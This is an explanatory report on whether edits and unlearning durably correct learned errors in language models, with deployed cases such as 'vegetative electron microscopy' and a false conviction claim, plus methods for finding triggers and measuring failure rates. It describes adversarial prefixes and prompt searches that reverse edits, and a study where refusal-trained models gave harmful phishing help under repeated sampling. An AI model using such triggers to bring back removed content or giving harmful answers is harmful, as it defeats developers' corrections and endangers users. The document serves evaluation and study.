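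The researchers almost certainly edited the held-out facts. If they had not, this result would mean little, because the earlier answers would never have gone away. The description of the setup mentions editing only with the training facts, but the abstract refers to "held-out edited facts". The efficacy scores of 0.85–0.97 are also for the held-out facts, and a model without edits scores far lower. In a test by Cheng and colleagues, for example, an unedited Llama 2 scored 20% on 100 CounterFact facts.

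The prefix can't have stored the answers to questions it wasn't trained on. It might have learned which answers are common for each type of question, for instance that French is a good guess for a mother tongue. That would explain some of the recovered answers, but the rest must come from the edited model's weights.

Measurements inside the models edited with MEMIT fit the formula above. The prefix changed the activations at the subject's last token, and the edit's contribution there shrank by 64% to 87%, depending on the model. The original answer then gained probability in the later layers, at about the same depth as in the unedited model. But the edit's contribution shrank by a similar amount for facts that MEMENTO failed to recover, so weakening the edit isn't enough to bring the answer back.

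A version made of ordinary text worked less well. An automated search chose 16 tokens that anyone could paste in front of a question, and they restored the earlier prediction for an average of 49.0% of the held-out facts (range 43% to 56%).

### The same words split into different tokens

An edit can fail even if the wording of the question stays the same. Most text can be split into tokens in many ways, but a model's software normally uses one standard split. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, gave edited models the same prompts under 30 random alternative splits. They tested five models, five editing methods and one unlearning method, using only facts that each model had originally answered correctly. On average, 38.6% of the alternative splits produced the answer from before the update.

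The effect of the update is easier to judge against the same model's earlier behaviour. In one case, the model gave its original answer under only 70.1% of the alternative splits before editing, because unusual splits already make a model less reliable. After editing, it still gave that answer under 43.8% of them. It gave neither the old answer nor the new one under another 26.5%, and the new one under only about 30%.

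These prompts are as equivalent as possible because every character is the same. Users can't choose how text is split into tokens in an ordinary chat window, but they can when they run an open model on their own computers. A typo or missing space also changes how nearby text is split, so a milder version of the effect might occur in normal use, but these experiments don't show how often.

### Corrections lost in later training

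Companies often train a model further after correcting it, which can accidentally undo the correction. Cheng and colleagues edited models and then finetuned them on other material, mainly questions that test common sense. They compared 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of finetuning.

Some combinations of model, editing method and finetuning method lost most of their edits, while others lost almost none. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2 with a method called AlphaEdit, efficacy on zsRE was 93.23%. It fell to 50.45% after LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights, and to 24.36% after full finetuning, which adjusts all the weights. For GPT-J edited with MEMIT, full finetuning lowered efficacy only from 99.10% to 98.74%.

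Freezing the edited layers during finetuning did not preserve the edits. In one test with 1,000 edits to Llama 2, efficacy fell from 100% to 90.55% when the researchers finetuned all the layers, but to 60.3% when they finetuned only the unedited ones. They suggest that the unedited layers had to change more to learn the new task. A correction therefore depends on layers that were not edited.

A model that loses an edit does not always return to its original answer. One edit had changed the country of an Indian television programme to Poland, and after finetuning the model said "India" again. But when another model lost an edit that had changed a man's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, it answered "London". Cheng and colleagues found that models often gave a common word of the same kind. A drop in efficacy therefore shows only that the model has lost the correction, and finding out whether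 the old error has returned requires reading the answers.

### Unlearned facts that related facts still imply

A model may no longer state a fact but still answer "yes" to related statements that imply it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested five unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 200 encyclopedia facts for each model. After unlearning, they asked the models to answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" to statements about related people, places and organisations. Another language model then looked at the statements that still got a "yes" and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they implied the target fact.

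One fact targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Afterward, the model was no longer confident of this, but it still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target fact from these two, although they only suggest it.

Effectiveness here is the average relative fall in the judge's rating, so a fall from 5 to 2 counts as 0.6. In most settings, effectiveness was at least 20% lower when the judge considered related facts than when the test covered only the target. But the unlearned model never had to state the target fact, so the figures measure what a clever reader could infer from its other answers rather than failure rates.

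After a model unlearns a false claim, the errors likely to remain are consequences of that claim. Suppose a developer removed the claim that Mount Bartle Frere is 1,622 metres high. The model might still give its height as 5,322 feet, because old brochures printed both figures and the unlearning covered only the one in metres.

Removing more of the surrounding facts made unlearning more effective but damaged other knowledge. SCRUB, applied to all of Llama's weights, scored 0.959 on the target facts alone and 0.658 with related facts included, but the model kept its earlier answer on only 14.5% of the neighbouring facts that should not have changed. Negative preference optimisation with LoRA gave a much better trade-off, scoring 0.690 and 0.585 and leaving 93.6% of the neighbouring answers unchanged. The same combination barely worked on Qwen, where it scored 0.055 and 0.004, so success on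 one model is a poor guide to success on another.

### Whether a corrected error would return in the same way

Most of these experiments replaced a true fact with a false one, so when the original answer came back, it was usually true. A developer correcting a learned error does the opposite, and an overwritten falsehood might not return as readily.

There is some reason to expect a corrected error to reappear under some prompts. The editing formula contains only activations and weights, so it works the same way whether the new answer is true or false. If models store falsehoods as they store truths, which is likely but untested, both kinds of edit should miss some prompts, and the model could still give its old answer to those.

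But a true fact appears in more documents, and many other facts agree with it. After training, a model usually gives some probability to the correct answer to a common misconception, but very little to the false answers in CounterFact. Slocum and colleagues found that false claims were easier to plant if the model already gave them some probability, and the same should hold for corrections. These experiments therefore probably overstate how often a common outdated fact would return after an edit. They may be a better guide to errors that nothing in the training text contradicted, such as the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy".

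There is little direct evidence. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a GPT-style model answering from memory made an apparent error, placing Ramalinaceae, a family of lichens, under Lamiales, an order of flowering plants. An edit changed the answer to the correct order, Lecanorales. After finetuning, the model just repeated "Ramalinaceae", so the correction was lost but the original error did not return.

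The MEMENTO results may already contain the data for a better test. Its recovery score counts any match with the unedited model's top prediction, correct or not. The unedited models answered only 35.8% of the factual prompts correctly on average, so many of the restored predictions were probably not correct answers. Some would have been filler words such as "the", but others may have been factual errors. Baser and colleagues could isolate the facts each model originally got wrong and report how often the same wrong answer came back.

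### How far an optimised prefix resembles a user's prompt

MEMENTO shows that some input can restore an earlier answer, but a user may never come across one. The version that reached 80.07% can't be typed, because its 16 lists of numbers don't correspond to words. For the text version, GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10<sup>75</sup> sequences of 16 tokens. Many of them might work, but the search used the model's weights and a list of the original answers, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

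The prefixes also raised the share of correct answers across the three unedited models, from 35.8% to 55.1% according to a judge model. Under a stricter rule, which required the reply to begin with the reference answer, the share rose from 21.1% to 50.9%. The larger gain under the stricter rule suggests that the prefix partly led the models to answer at once instead of continuing an unfinished sentence, such as "Koke plays as", in some other way.

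Part of the apparent reversal of edits may be a general improvement in recall, like the one Calderon and colleagues got by letting models think before they answered. This can't be the whole explanation, because a habit of answering at once would help the new answer as much as the old one. A useful control would be a prefix trained only to improve recall in an unedited model. If that prefix also reversed edits, then edits could be reversed without training specifically for that, and ordinary prompts that help recall might reverse them too.

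The true-or-false test produced less striking figures than MEMENTO, but it is more informative about everyday use because it did not require optimisation, access to the weights or knowledge of the earlier answer.

### What correction can achieve, and at what cost

Edits generally hold up when someone rephrases the question. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit, Cheng and colleagues measured 100% efficacy and a paraphrase score of 95.75% on CounterFact. This is a good result for a small change to the weights if a developer wants to correct the answer to a common question. It is less impressive if the new answer is only slightly more probable than the old one, which these scores can't rule out.

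Corrections that cover more prompts tend to change more of the model's other answers. In the tokenisation tests, Baser and colleagues found that corrections made by finetuning were more robust to alternative splits than those made by editing, but their side effects on related facts were 5.2 times as large. Adding the problematic splits to later edits also helped, but it disturbed more neighbouring facts.

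Luo and colleagues report a similar trade-off after comparing AlphaEdit with an unlearning method on 13 models of 1 to 123 billion parameters. Editing worked with little data, but it could also change facts that should have stayed the same, and it made models less reliable on unfamiliar questions. Unlearning was more stable but often failed to update facts that should have changed with the target. Finetuning with LoRA was the least reliable of the three methods.

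Synthetic document finetuning worked far better than weight editing for Slocum and colleagues, so it may be a stronger option for developers who need to make an important correction. But 40,000 documents is a lot of text to correct the height of one mountain, and the documents would have to state the new height without repeating the old one at length, even with a warning attached.

Retraining from scratch offers the strongest guarantee, as Baser, Yeo and their colleagues note, but it costs too much to repeat for every mistake. A correction may have to wait until the developer trains its next model. Even then, retraining on the same documents would probably reproduce the error, so the developer first has to remove or outweigh the pages that still give the old height.

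Retrieval puts a current source in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. It can work very well, as it did when Hu and colleagues added profiles to their questions about scientists. But it adds text to every question and depends on whatever the search returns, true or false. The old error also remains in the weights and may come back whenever the search doesn't run. Filtering the output leaves the error in the weights too, and only stops the answer from reaching the user.

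How much these gaps matter depends on the reason for the correction. If a model has memorised someone's home address, even one prompt that recovers it may be unacceptable. But people are unlikely to search for a string of tokens that brings back the old height of a mountain. A correction that cut the rate of that error from 24% to 1% on the questions people ask would prevent about 96% of the wrong answers, even if a determined researcher could still recover the old figure.

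## Reports of learned errors in deployed systems

People usually discover learned errors in commercial models by chance. They then have to work backwards from the model's answer to find the source, because outside the laboratory nobody plants the false claim or records which training documents contained it.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The best-documented case is the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Scanning electron microscopy is a standard laboratory technique, but no vegetative kind exists. "Vegetative" describes plant growth or, in bacteria, cells that are growing rather than dormant.

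In November 2022, a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a paper on removing ibuprofen from wastewater and commented on it on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers. The chemist also told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for fraudulent papers. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers problems in scientific publishing, Magazinov searched Google Scholar and found several more papers with the phrase, most with authors from Iran.

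Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a two-column article of 1959, where "the vegetative cell wall" in the left column is directly opposite "by means of electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across the page joins the two. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, attribute the phrase to faulty scans of two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*.

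An unrelated mistake later produced the same phrase. Two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, used "vegetative electron microscopy" in their English captions and abstracts. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so a typist or a translation program could easily confuse them. This explains the Iranian papers better than a misread page from 1959 does. It also fits a later correction by the publisher MDPI, which changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" in one paper.

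By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. Springer Nature had retracted the ibuprofen paper the year before, citing a compromised peer review and "nonstandard phrases" among other problems. Elsevier at first defended the wording of a paper in one of its journals. The journal's editor accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper used the supposed technique on cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

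Nobody knows how many of these authors got the phrase from a language model. The phrase in the two earliest Iranian papers can't have come from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Odd wording has other sources too. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist, runs a screening tool that searches for "tortured phrases", such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". In Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer*, he says that his team could reproduce such phrases with a rewriting program called Spinbot but not with language models. He was discussing a different paper, and misreading a column is a different error from choosing a clumsy synonym, but his result is a good reason not to assume that every bizarre phrase came from a chatbot.

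### Completing the old papers

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model from 2018, did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

The only figure they published comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, one of the models Simmons tested with the two heights of Mount Bartle Frere. The nonsense phrase was 2.2 times as likely as the next most likely prediction. If those had been the only two options, sampling at a temperature of 1 would have produced the phrase 69% of the time. The article doesn't give the number of trials for any model, so it is unclear how many completions "consistently" describes.

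The researchers estimated when the error arose by comparing models. Witzenberger told Freethink, in *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, that the phrase did not appear with models older than GPT-3, "so we know kind of when this must have happened". The team compared public information about each model's training data and identified Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, as the most likely source. They could do this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3.

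That is a reasonable inference, but the models differed in more than their data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. Larger models memorise more rare text, so GPT-2 might have failed to learn the phrase even from the same pages. BERT is a poor comparison because it fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it. Searching Common Crawl for the phrase would answer part of the question, but the archive runs to millions of gigabytes, and Snoswell and colleagues point out that few researchers outside large companies can afford to work at that scale.

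A completion is also imperfect evidence of what a model has read. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes finetuning a model on specially constructed examples, at least one of which looks like gibberish to a human. The model then continued a passage about tokenisation with much of the original wording. Such examples are unlikely to arise by accident, and no sensible reasoning leads to "vegetative electron microscopy", so GPT-3 had almost certainly seen the phrase or the merged columns somewhere. But the completions can't show whether it learned the phrase from the bad scans, the Iranian papers or both.

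By the time OpenAI and Anthropic trained GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, the web also contained more papers with the phrase and public comments about them. These models may therefore have learned the error from pages that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

The snippets were also unusually strong triggers. Like the Wikipedia passages that Calderon and colleagues used to test encoding, they closely resembled text the models had probably learned from. On the mixture account, a paragraph from a 1950s microbiology paper leads the model to put most of the weight on the kind of document that contained the mistake. The test is therefore good evidence that the phrase was in the weights, but much weaker evidence about whether a chemist who asked for help with a methods section would have received it, because Snoswell and colleagues report no prompts of that kind. They also do not report asking the models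 whether the technique exists.

Those questions matter more for current models. Since February 2025, news articles about the phrase have appeared in several languages, all explaining that it is nonsense. A model trained on them will probably deny that the technique is real if asked. It might still complete the old snippets with the phrase, much as the model with the false law of gravity used that law in calculations but rejected it in a critique. Press accounts such as *Давня друкарська помилка інфікувала нейромережі*, from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, still give GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 as the newest models tested. Anyone with access to a current model could repeat the test in an hour, and could add a direct question about the technique and a request to draft a methods section.

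### An outdated kidney formula

An outdated medical formula can do more harm than a nonsense phrase. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, in a patient's blood to estimate how well the kidneys work. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In 2021, two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula that leaves race out.

The multiplier could affect treatment. In the United States, patients generally start accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant once the estimate falls to 20 or below. A Black patient whose estimate was 18 before the adjustment would have had a recorded value of 20.9, just above the cutoff.

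Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, tested whether chatbots still repeated discredited ideas about race. They asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each, including how to calculate kidney function and a Black man's lung capacity. All four models gave some race-based answers, and a model's answers to the same question sometimes differed. On kidney function, ChatGPT and GPT-4 justified the old adjustment for race with false claims about Black people's muscle mass.

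The race multiplier fits the definition of a learned error well. It had been standard for over a decade, so textbooks, hospital websites and online calculators all included it, and it had been corrected only about two years before the researchers ran their test. Some of the other questions concerned false beliefs about biological differences, such as the idea that Black people have thicker skin. No medical body had to withdraw those beliefs, but enough people hold them for a model to learn them.

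Repeating each question was a strength of this study, but five runs would still miss many errors that appear occasionally. The researchers also did not vary the wording systematically, so their results show the effect of random sampling more clearly than the effect of the prompt.

The Associated Press reported that OpenAI and Google said in response that they were working to reduce bias in their models. Google added that people should not rely on Bard for medical advice. The companies have since replaced all four models. Rerunning the nine questions on the newer models, with more repetitions and some rewordings, would be an inexpensive way to check whether they still give the old formula.

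A smaller test shows how easily a question's wording can confuse the result. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why are so many scientific articles wrong about the disease I study?* (2026), a researcher describes asking several chatbots "is human brucellosis endemic in 170 countries?" Brucellosis is an infection that people catch from animals, and scientific articles apparently repeat the 170 figure without good evidence. The researcher concluded that the answers underscored the risks of using chatbots to produce science. But the question contains the figure, so a chatbot that said "yes" might only have been agreeing with the user. Asking how many countries have endemic brucellosis, without suggesting a figure, would distinguish a learned number from agreement with the user.

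### A false conviction and a blocked name

Some of the most serious complaints have come from people falsely described in a chatbot's answers. Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, had once worked for a banknote-printing subsidiary of the country's central bank. He alerted the authorities to bribes paid to foreign officials and was never charged with a crime. In early 2023, members of the public told him that ChatGPT's answers listed him as one of the guilty parties. When reporters asked ChatGPT about his part in the affair, the answer was that he had gone to prison.

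Reuters reported in April 2023 that Hood's lawyers had given OpenAI 28 days to correct the error or face a defamation suit. Press coverage quoted individual replies but did not report how often ChatGPT made the claim or which prompt wordings produced it.

The claim that Hood had gone to prison may not have been a learned error, because no known document said so. The more likely explanation is the overshadowing that Zhang, Li and colleagues described. Hood's name appeared in many articles about bribery, and most people named in such articles are there because someone accused them.

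Hood never took the company to court. Benj Edwards reported in Ars Technica in December 2024 that OpenAI had agreed within the 28 days to filter out the false statements. By the time of his report, users had discovered that ChatGPT would stop with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names, including Hood's. Another was "David Mayer", which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

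An output filter is separate software that checks a model's text before the user sees it. Edwards reported that the same names caused no problems in OpenAI's interface for developers, which suggests that the block was part of the ChatGPT website, not the model. A tester who used only the website would have measured a failure rate of zero for the claim about Hood. That rate would have been accurate for the website's users, but it would not have measured what the model had learned.

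Such filters also remove true statements. While the name "David Mayer" was blocked, ChatGPT couldn't write about anyone with that name. Snoswell and colleagues similarly object to filtering "vegetative electron microscopy" out of training data, because the filter would also delete every article that explains the mistake, including their own. A filter that looks for a name also misses answers that refer to "the mayor" instead.

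### Answers that depend on a web search

Most people now use models inside larger systems. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that deployed assistants add tools such as web search, file reading and memory of earlier sessions to the underlying model. When such an assistant answers correctly, the fact may have come from a page it just retrieved.

In April 2023, the BBC found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could search the web, correctly described Hood as a whistleblower. The reply also mentioned ChatGPT's false claim, so it must have drawn on recent news coverage. It therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have repeated the error without search.

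The same uncertainty arises in a complaint that noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, made to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. A Norwegian man had asked ChatGPT who he was. The reply included his correct home town and the correct number and sex of his children, but also a false story that he had murdered two of them and gone to prison for 21 years. Noyb searched newspaper archives for another person whose history might have been mixed up with his and found nobody, so the story was probably invented. OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained web search. Noyb accepted that ChatGPT no longer produced the story, but argued that the false information might still be inside the model, and that European law on accurate personal data would apply to it there too.

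Both sides could be right, because a search changes the prompt but not the weights. One person's accidental test suggests that an outdated answer can appear when the search is off. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 shortly before its release. TechCrunch reported that the model kept answering that the year was 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles and images as proof of the date, it responded that he had faked them. He then realised that he had not switched on its search tool. Once he did, its responses agreed with him about the date.

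This was a single conversation about an unusual fact. A model's training text can't include the year in which someone will later use the model, so 2024 was a sensible guess from old evidence. The comparison is still useful because the same weights produced an outdated claim without search and a correct one with it. Text that the user pasted in did not have the same effect as text from the search tool.

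Search can also introduce an error that the model never learned. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, advised a user to add glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. 404 Media traced the advice to a joke on Reddit. Google said that AI Overviews draws on pages from its search index, and that some of its bad answers had come from jokes and forum posts among those pages. It then limited the use of satire and user posts. Freethink instead presents the glue advice as a case of flawed training data, like the misread columns.

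Reddit posts are common in training text, so the model might also have learned the joke. Asking the same model the same question with search switched off could have separated the two explanations. An answer without glue would have shown that the fault lay in the search results, so changing the weights would not have helped. If the answer still mentioned glue, limiting the search results would have hidden a learned error that other products built on the same model could still produce.

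### The answers nobody reports

A single authentic reply proves that a system can make an error. If the error is as distinctive as "vegetative electron microscopy", the reply can also help identify its source. But measuring how common an error is requires counting correct answers too, and people rarely report those. Omiye and colleagues collected 45 answers per model, but physicians had chosen the questions because they expected problems with the answers, so the share of bad answers would not apply to medical questions in general.

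Reports are also biased towards errors that are funny, offensive or defamatory. An assistant's advice to put glue on pizza made headlines around the world, but an assistant that gives an outdated height for a mountain is unlikely to attract a complaint, because the person who asked will probably never find out. Outdated facts may therefore be far more common in deployed systems than the published cases suggest, although those cases cannot be used to estimate how much more common.

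Follow-up reports are weak evidence that an error is gone. When a journalist asks the original question again and gets a correct answer, the company may have retrained the model, added a filter or switched on search, or the answer may have been correct by chance. Companies often make such changes without announcing them, and chat websites seldom let users go back to the earlier version. The journalist also usually repeats the prompt that the company had most reason to fix.

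The method that traced "vegetative electron microscopy" has a similar limit because, as Freethink notes, researchers can look for the origin of a flawed output only once they know it exists. Snoswell and colleagues could trace the phrase because a chemist happened to notice a strange line in a wastewater paper.

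## Finding triggers and measuring failure rates

To avoid relying on chance discoveries, testers have to search for prompts that trigger an error. They then have to measure separately how often the error appears in ordinary use, because the search deliberately collects the prompts on which the model does worst.

### Searching with ordinary queries

The main search methods, roughly in order of cost, are:

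| Method | Access needed | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed question set | Ordinary queries | Errors that someone has already listed | Other facts and other wordings |
| Paraphrases | Ordinary queries | Errors that depend on how a question is worded | Triggers outside the question itself |
| Added context or a new format | Ordinary queries | Errors that depend on the surroundings, such as a table | Contexts that nobody tried |
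| Repeated sampling | Many queries and a temperature setting | Errors that a prompt brings out only occasionally | Errors under other prompts |
| Token probabilities | Reported probabilities, or the weights | How close a known wrong answer is to appearing | Wrong answers that nobody thought to check |
| Adaptive search | Many queries, a second model and sometimes token probabilities | New errors near known ones, or the worst wording of a question | Errors unlike those it started from |

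A fixed question set takes one query per question, and testers can rerun it on a new model or after a correction. To detect learned errors, each entry should include the wrong answer that used to circulate, so that testers can count 1,622 metres separately from other wrong heights. But no fixed set could cover everything a model might get wrong. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used a copy of English Wikipedia that had 28.8 million paragraphs. Published lists also leak into training data, and a model may then do well on the listed questions but no better on others.

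Testing paraphrases multiplies the cost by the number of wordings. Predicting which wordings will fail would save money, and *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) provides a dataset for testing such predictions. But according to the paper, language models can write variations of a prompt without being able to predict which will work best, so testers still have to run them. Ten paraphrases were enough for Kim and colleagues to label most errors consistently. Still, paraphrases from a single model will include only the kinds of rewording that model tends to produce.

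Changing the format or adding irrelevant text can uncover triggers that paraphrasing would miss, such as the table of Australian states. No one can test every context, but theories of why the prompt matters can help in choosing which to try first. One might try formats with no room to express doubt, or requests to continue an old document. Tests that add text also need a matched control, such as the bank balance of 1,633 dollars that Simmons could have used.

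Testers should report the failure rate for each format separately, because an overall rate doesn't show which format causes the failures. If tables made up one in 50 of the prompts and brought out the old height half the time, and no other format failed, the overall failure rate would be about 1%.

### Repeated sampling and token probabilities

Checking one answer per prompt can miss many failures that repeated sampling finds. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse such requests. One request was for help with an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one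 harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Counting every request with at least one failure means that a few scoring mistakes can greatly change the result. If the model that judged the answers wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests with no real failures would appear to have failed. The judge flagged far fewer of Olmo's requests, so false alarms probably don't explain most of Llama's 74%. But anyone who samples on this scale should have a person check the flagged answers.

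Token probabilities can replace hundreds of samples. A single request was enough for Simmons to learn that GPT-4o gave the old height a probability of 0.7%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used three such measures to estimate how likely a model was to explain how to make a dangerous substance, such as chlorine gas:

- The probability of one exact sentence takes a single pass through the network, but it misses the same instructions in other words.
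- The probability of a keyword, given the start of that sentence, is just as cheap, but it matters only if a user can write the start of the model's answer.
- The share of sampled answers that contain the keyword is closest to what a user would see, but it costs much more.

The measures that take little compute work well for outdated numbers, which are short and can be written in only a few ways. But the probability of "622" right after "1," may differ from its probability in a chat answer that opens with a sentence about the 2016 survey. The probability right after "1," is an even poorer guide to what a model will answer after a page of reasoning.

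### Searches that learn from earlier failures

In an adaptive search, the errors found so far determine the next questions. Stochastic error ascent, a search method built by Song and colleagues, begins with 40 Wikipedia paragraphs from 13 broad categories. GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions about each paragraph, and the model under test answers them. If the model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the software finds paragraphs with similar content and draws the next 40 from those. It also stops searching from paragraphs that lead to few further errors. Twenty rounds produce 20,000 questions.

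The eight models tested got an average of 38% of the resulting questions wrong, compared with 30% of the same number of questions from AutoBencher, an earlier method that also searches for difficult topics. The adaptive step seems to matter, because the error rate barely rose over successive rounds when the researchers chose paragraphs at random.

A full run cost between about $29 and $77 per model, and most of the variation came from the price of the answers. For DeepSeek-V3, writing the questions cost $30.21 and answering them cost $1.26. That model got 42% of its questions wrong in the comparison with AutoBencher. If that rate held over the full run, each wrong answer cost about 0.4 cents. Each missing fact probably cost more to find, because the software asks several rephrased versions of each question.

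The 38% is the failure rate on facts found by a search designed to find hard ones, not on Wikipedia facts in general. The answer key is also only as accurate as Wikipedia. Five students checked 1,000 questions and found every answer in the corresponding paragraph, but if the paragraph is out of date, a model that gives the current figure is marked wrong.

Song and colleagues' method has a more serious limit for anyone looking for triggers. They rephrased the questions to avoid errors caused by how a question happened to be worded, so the method finds facts that a model lacks but tends to miss facts that it gets wrong under only one wording.

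*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) searches for wordings, rather than facts, that trigger errors. It starts with 347 multiple-choice questions that all the tested models answered correctly, and targets the most likely wrong option for each. One language model proposes rewordings, and the software keeps those that make the wrong option more probable. A stronger model then checks that each remaining prompt has the same meaning and right answer as the original, and adds no information. The most effective prompts become the starting point for the next round. For example, the method can turn "What is the value of *p* in 24 = 2*p*?" into "If doubling the value of *p* results in 24, what is *p*?"

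This search needs the target model's token probabilities but not its weights, so Liang and colleagues could also run it on commercial models such as GPT-4o mini. They report that longer and more varied wordings were more likely to cause errors.

The method is well suited to finding resurfaced errors because it starts from correct answers. But the prompt lists the wrong answer as an option, so a model may choose that answer without having learned it. The method also requires prompts to have the same meaning, which would exclude the request for a table of Australian states because the table needs much more than one height. Users may also never write the prompts found this way, as with the optimised prefixes that reversed model edits.

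A tester could combine the two methods by using the first to find topics on which a model is unreliable, then applying the second to facts in those topics that the model still gets right.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Comparing wordings is useful only if the scoring works equally well for all of them. Earlier research treated the variation between wordings as a property of the model. *POSIX* (2024), for example, proposed an index of prompt sensitivity. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this variation comes from rigid scoring.

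For multiple-choice questions, many tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and don't score what it writes. For open questions, a script may search for an answer in a fixed format. If the script is set to match "1,611 metres" and the model writes "1611 m", the script marks a correct answer wrong. A small change in the instructions can make the model switch formats, which looks like a loss of knowledge.

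Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. With the rigid method, Google's Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. (The paper gives the new range as 0.17, which is impossible for 12 values with that standard deviation and may be a misprint for 0.017.) The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

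This is strong evidence against the most dramatic claims about how much rewording an instruction changes a model's overall accuracy. It also fits the results of Calderon and colleagues, who found no significant difference between Wikipedia's phrasing and conversational phrasing.

Changes in individual answers are another matter. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. This is how often the marking was the same under every template:

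| Benchmark | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six combined | 73% |

Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. But they also mean that for 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. Rigid scoring and random sampling can't explain this, because people marked the answers and the models used greedy decoding.

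For SimpleQA, the benchmark closest to this report's subject, the result changed for only six of 50 questions. The 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 5% to 24%. The templates changed only the instructions and the answer format, so rewording the questions might have had a larger effect. A model that got a question wrong under all 12 templates counted as consistent, even if it gave 12 different answers.

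Even with better scoring, a model can still answer a question correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another, which is the finding that matters most for learned errors. The results for Mount Bartle Frere don't depend on this kind of scoring, since Simmons read the probabilities and the heights directly.

Language models used as judges have a similar weakness. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests it with 880 items, each judged under two instructions that ask for the same decision in different words. According to the paper, a judge can agree well with people on average while changing its verdict on individual items, and it may also give different verdicts when the same prompt is repeated. Testers should therefore measure that variation before attributing a change to the wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also describes judges whose verdicts change systematically between instructions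 meant to be equivalent.

For a known outdated number, testers can avoid most of these problems by searching the answers for "1,622", "1622" and "5,322" and reading the matches. The reading is necessary because the old height may appear only in a statement that surveyors have corrected it. It takes little time when matches are rare.

### What a run without failures rules out

If a prompt brings out an error with probability *p* on each draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* draws is

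$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Simmons found that GPT-4o gave the old height 0.7% of the time. At that rate, a tester would have about a 50% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 draws, and would need 427 draws for a 95% chance.

The same formula shows how much a tester can conclude from seeing no errors. Suppose that a model answers 3,000 independently chosen prompts, once each, without a failure. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

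$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 prompts the bound is about 0.1%. That sounds reassuring, but it still allows 1,000 failures in a million queries.

The textbook margin of error is no help after a run with no failures. It is proportional to the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the observed failure rate and *n* is the number of answers, so it comes out as zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such formulas for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. When errors are rare, the formulas remain unreliable in much larger tests, because they rely on an approximation that needs a reasonable number of failures as well as a large number of answers.

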